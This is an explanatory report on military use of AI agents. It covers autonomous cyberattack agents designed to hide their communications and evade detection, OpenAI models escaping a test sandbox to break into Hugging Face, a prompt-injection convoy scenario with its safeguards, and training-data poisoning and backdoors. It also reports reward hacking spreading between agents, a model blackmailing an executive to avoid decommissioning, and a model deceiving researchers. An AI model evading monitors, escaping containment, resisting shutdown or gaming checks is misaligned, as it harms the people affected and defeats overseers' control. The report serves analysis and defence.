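A HACCA needs offensive abilities to carry out multi-stage attacks against well-defended networks, avoid detection and keep its access for weeks or longer. It also needs operational abilities to keep itself running. Ordinary malware needs few of these because its human owners rent the servers and pay the bills. The researchers divided a HACCA's activity into five tactics, and a state that directs the agent can do some of this work for it.

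| Tactic | What the agent does | How far can a state do it instead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Establish infrastructure | Sets up and maintains the computers and software it runs on | Almost entirely, though the infrastructure may help investigators identify the state |
| Coordinate | Keeps many copies working to one plan | In part; people can't direct thousands of copies minute by minute |
| Acquire resources | Obtains computing power and money | Almost entirely |
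| Evade detection and shutdown | Hides, and continues if defenders remove some copies | In part; the agent has to hide itself inside the target network |
| Adapt and improve | Changes its methods after a failure and improves its tools | In part; the state can send updates only while it has a connection |

The more a state helps its AI agent, the more evidence it leaves of its involvement. A government that wants to deny responsibility therefore has a reason to give the agent more independence, which makes the agent harder to control.

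For armed forces, the main advantage of a HACCA would be shorter preparation. A human team may spend months studying a military target before it can attack, so it has to guess long in advance which systems will matter in a war. A HACCA might do that work on demand. A HACCA would also leave defenders less time to respond, and they already have little. The security firm CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminal intruders took 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they compromised to a second.

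However, an agent that tries a thousand things a minute is easy to notice, so machine speed suits sabotage better than spying. The limited bandwidth of a tactical radio network would also slow an agent down.

The US Army has rehearsed for an enemy that attacks quickly and in large numbers. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) described an exercise in April in which the Army and executives from companies including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike worked through an imaginary Indo-Pacific crisis with continuous cyberattacks. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quoted an official who said the adversary in the scenario was launching thousands of autonomous attacks at the same time.

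The figure of thousands was part of the script, and nobody has disclosed a real attack like it on a military network. But the volume alone would strain defenders, because human analysts already struggle to keep up with the data from the Army's sensors, according to DefenseScoop.

The researchers who defined HACCAs did not think any existed in early 2026, when AI systems still had trouble planning over long periods, keeping track of what they had done and recovering from errors. They roughly estimated that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if progress continued at its recent pace.

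### Evidence from real attacks and tests

The clearest case of a state using AI agents to attack is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude models to build agents that attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

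That percentage measures the amount of work, and people still made the decisions that matter most in a military operation, such as whom to attack and whether to go further. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work. Few of the intrusions succeeded. The targets were live organisations with real defences, which makes the campaign better evidence than a laboratory test, but Anthropic didn't name them or say that any of their networks was military.

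The hackers also depended on a service run by Anthropic, an American company, which is how it caught them and could close their accounts. A state that ran a capable model on its own computers would have no outside company watching. More careful attackers will probably do this, which will make them harder to study.

A second piece of evidence comes from an accident. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No enemy was involved, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. But the models broke into a real company's systems without anyone directing them to, which is a large part of what a state would want from an attacking agent.

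Defenders performed badly too. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI now warns that hostile groups may adopt teams of attacking agents.

Government tests give exact scores, but under easier conditions. In late 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the best models succeeded about half the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 80 minutes. In April 2026 it published a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, run on a practice network called a range. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Companies have since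 released stronger models.

The range had no defenders watching for the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it couldn't tell from this test whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The result shows that an AI can connect many stages of an attack, which partly answers the doubt about integrating a MAICA, but it doesn't show that the AI can do so undetected.

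Success rates also matter more against an alert defender than on a test range. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take human experts about six and a half hours. For an 80 percent chance, the task length fell to 55 minutes. Some steps in an attack allow only one try, and an agent that fails half of those will rarely last for weeks inside a classified network.

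Some military writing sounds more certain. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a US government research agenda, describes agents as already planning and executing complex tasks in attack and defence. Its sources for this include the British institute and Anthropic, so it isn't separate confirmation.

### The US Army's attack agents

The US Army is trying to build something close to the malware that NATO's researchers feared. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, uses leaked documents to describe ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme. Its agents would move through an adversary's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. In a document for potential contractors, the command described the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive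 missions.

Much of this is also in public records. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a web page for contractors that requires the tool to "operate with minimal human oversight" and to work on both cloud and air-gapped systems. In an example from the Army's slides, the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices on the same network and makes a version of itself for each kind of device.

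Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the Army picked one on October 8, 2026 without naming the winner. In the slides, the prototype was due about November 23, roughly six months after the start of work. The contract was still unwritten in October, so the Army probably could not meet that date.

Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article, reports that the Army could set triggers in advance to determine what the agents attack and where. The agents would send back as little information as possible, hide the messages they did send and delete themselves when they finished. Biddle compared them to a computer worm.

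These requirements follow from where the agents would work. An agent on an air-gapped network can't ask its operators for permission, and every message it sends from a watched network might expose it. IST-152 concluded that a defender on a cut-off vehicle must act alone, and the same reasoning applies to the attacker. An agent on an air-gapped system also can't consult a large model in an American data centre, so it may be closer to a worm with preset rules than to a HACCA.

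Biddle's sources worried most that the agents might reach systems other than their targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent going through an American water utility to reach a control system the adversary had hidden there might take down the utility too. William Marcellino of RAND said current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea.

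Biddle also listed recent incidents in which AI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. Besides Hugging Face, the targets included Australian government computers and RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Army Cyber Command didn't answer questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

Its commander has described a more cautious approach to defence. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said of agents that search the Pentagon's own network for intruders, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He was talking about defence and about what the Army does today, so this doesn't contradict the ECHOTRIBBLE documents. But if the Army gives its attack agents more freedom than its defensive ones, it will take the larger risk on networks it understands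 less well.

ECHOTRIBBLE may not be the American military's first use of AI in attacks. The introduction to an issue of The BYTE, a US military publication, lists offensive cyber operations among the current uses of AI but gives no details. No comparable documents from China or Russia are public. But both countries have the same reasons to want such a tool, so defenders can reasonably guess that their requirements resemble the Army's.

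### How an attack could start a nuclear crisis

NC3, the system for nuclear warnings and orders, shares equipment with ordinary military operations, an overlap experts call entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles and also detect the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. The US military's AEHF communications satellites can carry a president's nuclear orders as well as messages between conventional forces.

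Suppose that two nuclear powers are close to war, and one sends an agent to disrupt the other's conventional missile defences. The agent spreads to a ground station that also handles nuclear warning, or breaks something that the station relies on. Officers on the receiving side see part of their warning system fail, but can't tell whether it was an accident or the enemy disabled it to prepare for a nuclear strike. If they believe a strike is coming, they may feel they have to use their weapons before they lose them. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which would have to detect it, judge what it means and decide how to respond within that time.

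Agents add to this danger. If they make attacks on military systems cheaper, states will probably carry out more of them and have more chances to hit the wrong system. Agents are also harder to predict than ordinary malware, so a commander may approve an operation with too much confidence about where it will stop.

States have hacked each other for decades with very little serious escalation. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, but no government treated it as a reason for war. After an attack on most targets, governments would still have time to talk. An attack on banks or hospitals could do great harm, but it wouldn't force a nuclear decision within minutes. A state that deliberately wrecks another's ports or power grid has probably already accepted the risk of conventional war. But if an attack hits systems tied to nuclear forces, the victim may not be able to wait for an explanation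 before responding.

Senior American commanders have judged that the present NC3 system faces little cyber threat, but it has had serious flaws. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2017 that a weakness found in the 1990s might have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. The replacement system will have more connections to conventional forces, so an agent will have more ways to reach it by accident.

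False alarms have happened without any attacker. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and stood down. If an enemy AI agent had damaged those sensors, the officers could not have used them to rule out an attack.

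An attacker can avoid entangled systems only if it knows which ones they are. The United States and China have large intelligence services that can look for these systems. Smaller states would know less, and every nuclear power tries to keep this information secret. An agent that picks its own route has only the information its operators gave it and what it learns on the way, and a server that handles nuclear warning may look like any other server.

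Dubber and Lazar take some comfort from nuclear states saying that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions. Those statements don't cover an enemy AI agent that leaves the decision to people but changes what they can see.

A hotline could help if both sides still use it, but in November 2024 the Kremlin said that a special line for defusing crises with the United States was not in use. A hotline would also help less if the attacker's agent were designed to report back as little as possible. If the attacker's leaders were asked to explain a failing satellite link, they might not know where their agent had gone, so they couldn't honestly promise that it would leave the nuclear systems alone.

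## Tampering and misalignment in the military's own AI

An attacking agent has to break into a network before it can do harm there, but the models on GenAI.mil are already inside. If one of them starts giving bad advice, an enemy may have tampered with the model, its training data or the documents it reads. The company that supplies the model may have changed it. It is also possible that nobody interfered and the model is misaligned, meaning that it is pursuing an aim its developers never intended.

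CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, notes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools help to detect both. In 1991 an error in the timing software of a Patriot battery let through a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. Engineers could find that error because people had written the software line by line. But a neural network depends on as many as trillions of numbers set during training, and an engineer can't search them for the ones behind a bad recommendation, let alone tell whether an enemy, a supplier or chance put them there.

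The cause of a failure matters because the remedies differ. Deleting a forged document won't correct a model that learned the wrong aim in training, and retraining the model won't stop an enemy from forging another document. Neither step helps if the supplier withdraws its service during an operation. A government might retaliate against an enemy, but it would only renegotiate with a supplier.

### From a bad document to a bad recommendation

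Suppose a brigade's supply staff uses an AI planning assistant to choose routes for fuel convoys. Overnight, the assistant reads road surveys from local contractors, weather reports and messages from other units, and in the morning it recommends a route. The enemy can't access the assistant directly, so it breaks into a contractor's computer and adds a paragraph to a road survey. The paragraph instructs any AI that reads the file to treat the northern bridge as unsafe. The assistant then recommends the southern road, where the enemy has prepared an ambush.

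Security engineers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Several safeguards could still save the convoy.

| Stage | Safeguard that acts here | Why it may not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The survey arrives | Software checks who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way | The contractor is genuine, and the enemy changed the file before he sent it |
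| The assistant opens the survey | A filter looks for text addressed to an AI | Filters miss some of it |
| The assistant weighs the evidence | Its training teaches it to ignore orders found in documents | Training makes obedience rarer but doesn't end it |
| The assistant drafts a plan | It cites a source for each claim, and a second developer's model checks the plan | Both models rely on the same survey |
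| The assistant passes the plan on | Its permissions let it draft orders but not send them | Somebody may have widened the permissions to save time |
| An officer reads the plan | The officer can reject it | After 200 good plans, the officer may not open the survey |
| Investigators look back | Logs show which documents the assistant read | This helps only the next convoy |

A drone photograph of the northern bridge might help more than any of these, because the enemy would then have to forge two sources that agree.

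If the assistant recommends the southern road and nobody can find a forged paragraph, investigators can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. They first run the assistant again without the survey. If it now recommends the bridge, something in the survey was responsible. If it doesn't, they give the same documents to last month's version of the model. A different answer from that version suggests that an update was responsible. Both tests need many runs because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Investigators can also compare the digital fingerprint of the installed model with that of the supplier's copy to check whether anyone altered the file after delivery.

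If the files match and every version favors the southern road, the fault probably arose in training. An enemy may have poisoned the training data. Or the assistant may have learned that officers approve plans resembling earlier plans, and earlier convoys went south. Only the training records, which the supplier holds, could show which explanation is right. CNAS therefore wants the government to support cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

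### Poisoned training data

One way to check a dataset for poisoning before using it is to train a small test model on it and see whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a dataset can pass this test and still plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists alone, it never answered in German. The poisoned lists took effect only when mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael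 and to none of the others.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. It attaches German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the effect vanishes when the user asks about something else. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model, in which L is the share of the hidden trait that the trigger brings out:

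L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76 percent. The formula can't explain why about 50,000 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor in a Google model with no clean data.

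The effect also occurred with misalignment, not only with harmless behavior such as answering in German. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the measure used to grade a task. Each example came with a special instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 4.3 percent of test questions before training and 6.7 percent after training on these examples alone. The figure reached 15.7 percent when reward hacking made up only a fifth of the data and the model's own ordinary answers made up the rest. Under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5 percent, so a tester who never used the special instruction would have missed the increase.

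The result also held for a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as sevens. The classifier then mistook 9.8 percent of other patched digits for sevens, and this rose to 60.5 percent when they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. A military system that spots vehicles is far larger but also learns from labelled pictures.

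These experiments resemble an armed force adapting a commercial model by training it further on its own files. They are weaker evidence about the original training of a large model. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and poisoned data that they made themselves, and they didn't test larger models or training from scratch. An enemy would have to slip enough examples into the right dataset (about 500 among 100,000 clean ones in the German experiment) and choose a trigger that later turned up in real use. But earlier research that Clarke and colleagues cite suggests that even full training can be poisoned with few examples. About 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data.

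The lesson for a military buyer is to test the finished model as well as the separate datasets. When data from several sources will be mixed, Clarke and colleagues also suggest first removing marks that reveal where each example came from. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they took the names out of the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

### A supplier that can change the model

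A supplier can endanger a military customer without being hostile, because it sets the terms of use, trains the model to refuse some requests and decides when to issue updates. In 2026 the Pentagon treated an American AI company as this kind of threat.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's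 systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government's central argument is that the Pentagon shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority of the appeals court accepted this.

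Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. It had asked only for assurances about fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes a later petition in which the company said the ruling gave Hegseth power over every contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". The company added that he had not provided the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires.

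The courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found no credible threat behind it and concluded that the Pentagon was punishing the company for publicly criticising the administration's position in the contract talks. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude.

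Both rulings could stand in law because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, but they are harder to reconcile on the facts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

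The government argued mostly about capability and the company about intent. A defender has good reason to worry about capability, because intentions can change and an intruder or a disloyal employee at the supplier might use the same access. But any company that hosts or updates a model can influence it, so this argument applies just as well to Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models remain on GenAI.mil. The technology trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might trigger the designation.

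The Pentagon can reduce some of the risk by keeping a copy of a model on its own computers and installing updates only after testing them. On an air-gapped network, a supplier can't change anything unless somebody carries the change in. These measures protect against a sudden alteration or withdrawal, but they don't remove restrictions that the supplier built in during training, and a frozen copy soon falls behind newer models. CNAS recommends that agencies using AI for sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers, which would also let them use one company's model to check another's.

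### Misalignment without an enemy

A model can become misaligned by finding an easier way to earn its reward. In an experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In another experiment, an agent moved through obstacle courses to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. It learned to go right, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. The convoy assistant that prefers southern roads because officers used to approve them has a similar fault.

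Making a system more capable doesn't correct a wrongly learned goal and may make the effects worse. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong thing, a more capable version will be better at finding it. Tests may also miss the fault, because the system behaves correctly as long as conditions resemble those in training.

CNAS expects misalignment to appear more often in war, because war keeps producing situations that developers did not train for, including some that an enemy creates on purpose. Military work also conflicts with companies' usual training, which aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless. An armed force may want a model to withhold secrets from its own users, deceive an enemy and help to kill people, though only with authorisation. These concerns are reasonable, but CNAS acknowledges that researchers have hardly studied whether military settings make models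 misbehave more.

Much of the evidence comes from artificial tests. In June 2025 Anthropic placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. When the emails showed that a model would be decommissioned and that an executive was having an affair, the model often tried to blackmail the executive. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and CNAS agrees that models have behaved worse in experiments than in ordinary use. Tests can also understate misbehavior, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 percent for the previous version. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more.

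In a later case, Ray (2026) reported on September 28, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, an ability that armed forces also want in an agent.

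OpenAI supplies one of the models on GenAI.mil, so its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra bears directly on military users. The company's own tests caught the problem before any customer used the model. But those tests were also the safeguard that mattered, and a supplier under more commercial pressure might have applied a lower standard. Because the decision wasn't a controlled experiment, it doesn't show how often the model would have misbehaved on a military network, or whether the models already there share its faults to a lesser degree.

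### Cheating that spreads between agents

GenAI.mil hosts many agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave differently once it can see what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading commercial models.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but their instructions forbade writing code to satisfy it. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated by writing such code. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

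In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission and learn a method from the code itself, so rejecting the code removes the permission but still lets them see how to cheat.

The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem in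 those networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so cheating doesn't always spread.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. Other researchers have found a Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The military equivalent might be a group of agents that prepare maintenance reports, which software then checks. If the check wrongly rejects accurate reports and one agent finds a false entry that passes, the others may copy it, and a commander could believe that vehicles are ready when they aren't. Nobody has shown this happening. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. However, the mechanism requires only a bad check and a shared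 record, and both are common in large organisations.

The experiments also suggest some simple precautions. In one, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. Operators would therefore do better to repair the faulty check quickly and to remove rejected work from the shared record rather than label it. Giving each new task to a fresh agent should also help.

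### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress addressed several of these dangers in the defence act for 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reviews the main provisions in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity, covering threats such as model tampering, leaked data and prompt injection. Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and digital security standards against poisoned data, tampering and disloyal insiders. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, adds that the framework covers supply chains and model theft, and argues that its purchasing requirements will push companies to build in security from the start.

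These two sections are mostly about attackers. Apollo points out that an attacker could deliberately cause misalignment by poisoning a model's data, so the standards may prevent some misalignment. But a model that became misaligned in ordinary training could meet every security standard, because no attacker was involved.

Section 1533, which orders the assessments due in 2028, addresses the problem more directly. It creates a team to write a standard method for assessing models already in use and those the department may buy. Section 6603 has the intelligence agencies set testing standards for trustworthiness, in proportion to risk, and Section 224 allows the Pentagon to set up research institutes that could build realistic test environments for AI. None of the sections specifies what should happen when a supplier and the Pentagon disagree about how to use a model.

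### Testing for deception before purchase

Apollo wants the Pentagon to test models for scheming before it buys them. Scheming means secretly pursuing an unintended aim while appearing to cooperate. The armed forces already test equipment during development and again under operational conditions, and Apollo would add scheming tests to both stages. The Pentagon would set the highest acceptable failure rate in the test plan before testing began. Apollo runs such tests itself, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but setting the limit beforehand would make it harder for an eager buyer to excuse a bad result.

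A model that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If each of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users gave the model one task a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 5,000 failures a day. The 1 percent figure assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

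A badly designed test can make deception harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes state there that they intend to deceive the user. CNAS warns that if buyers reject any model that does this, suppliers could respond by training models to leave the statement out, without correcting the underlying problem. In Anthropic's experiments on models with deliberately planted backdoors, further safety training failed to remove the backdoors, so a buyer can't count on repairing a model after delivery.

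CNAS therefore also recommends tests that assume the model is working against its operators. A team gets the access the model would have, such as an email account or a code repository, and tries to do harm with it. If the network's safeguards stop the team, they may also stop a misaligned model of similar ability. This approach can work even if nobody catches the model lying, but the team must be at least as inventive as the model, which gets harder to ensure as models improve.

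### Limits on what a model can do

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also of Apollo Research, divide loss of control into degrees by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They used economic damage as a stand-in for severity to place 12 scenarios from earlier research on this scale.

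The scale helps distinguish a faulty office assistant from a catastrophe, but money is a poor measure of military harm. The ambushed fuel convoy would count only as a deviation even if the brigade lost a battle for lack of fuel, and a false warning of nuclear attack causes no financial loss until somebody acts on it.

Their practical advice doesn't rely on the scale. Stix and colleagues concentrate on an AI's surroundings, because researchers don't yet understand well which abilities and tendencies would make it escape control. They ask where an organisation uses the AI and for what, which tools and connections it has, and what its operators authorise it to do with them. They treat any military setting as potentially high-stakes and say that operators there should follow a long-standing security rule called least privilege, removing any tool the task doesn't need and restricting the rest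 to the minimum.

The convoy assistant needs to read road surveys and draft orders, but it doesn't need an email account, the power to send orders or access to the personnel files. These limits help whether the cause is a forged document, a supplier's update or misalignment, so they are especially useful while investigators are still working out which it was. They have much less effect on bad advice, since a paragraph of text from the assistant can be enough to send a convoy into an ambush.

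The limits on a system's access also tend to loosen. CNAS observes that a better model becomes more valuable when it has more data and closer links to command systems, so each improvement gives users a reason to widen the model's access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access. They doubt that solving alignment would end the danger, because an ordinary malfunction in a system with broad permissions could also lead to a loss of control.

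Human override, which the steering committee must study, is the remaining safeguard. Apollo connects it to an older Pentagon principle, that operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For the convoy assistant, an override is simple, since the officer picks another road. But an officer needs a reason to overrule the machine and enough time to look for one, and commanders adopted these systems partly to save time. An agent that takes hundreds of small actions an hour leaves even less opportunity. (Emergency shutdown of a system that resists is a harder problem.)

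### Speed and staffing

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy put speed ahead of perfect alignment. The argument for this is serious, because troops who wait years for a useful tool may die for lack of it, and China is adopting military AI too. The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, says the strategy defined Responsible AI as using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This definition addresses the danger of a supplier restricting a model, but not tampering or misalignment.

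The auditor's findings suggest that the department lacks the people to manage those dangers at the speed it wants. In February 2026 it reported 378 uses of AI, while most posts in the office that oversees Responsible AI were vacant. Oliverio reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for the programme were still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

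According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems that cooperation would have helped to solve. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own system of oversight. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter. The Pentagon agreed with the auditor's two recommendations: to define the council's role and to deal with the staff shortage.

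The auditor also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Ten systems are too few to represent all 378, and a system can be safe even if its requirements don't use the programme's vocabulary. But if nobody monitors a model's output, any drift in its recommendations will go unnoticed, whatever the cause.

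The staff shortage extends beyond one office. GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". If he is right, the trade-off between speed and safety is smaller than the strategy implies, because commanders will soon stop relying on a tool that misdirects convoys.

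In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department was also using GenAI.mil to help draft reports that Congress requires, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026). If those come to include the ones on AI that the defence act requires, a faulty model could influence what Congress learns about such faults.

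## Hardened networks and autonomous cyber defenders

Most defences against an AI intruder are the ones engineers already use against human intruders. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and commands the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, made this point after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026), Stanton sees no need for separate protection against commercial models that go astray, because the same measures keep an AI system out whether or not anyone meant it to attack.

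That is true of an AI that starts outside the network. But an AI can try far more routes in than a human team, and try them faster, so old weaknesses in the defences matter more. Armed forces are also experimenting with defenders that act without waiting for a person, and these can also do damage.

### Zero trust and separated networks

On an older office network, a firewall guards the edge and the machines inside mostly trust one another. An intruder who steals one password can often move from machine to machine until they find something valuable. Zero trust removes the trust between machines. When an officer's laptop requests a supply file, a checkpoint verifies the officer's identity, the laptop's condition and whether the officer's job requires that file before allowing that one request. Engineers also divide the network into many small compartments, a practice called micro-segmentation,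 so an intruder faces another checkpoint each time they try to move between compartments.

This design suits defence against AI agents because each refused request leaves a record, so an agent that repeatedly tries to gain access leaves many. It works less well against an agent that has taken over an account with wide permissions, since the checkpoints will approve anything that account is allowed to do. A flaw in the checkpoint software would also undermine the whole design.

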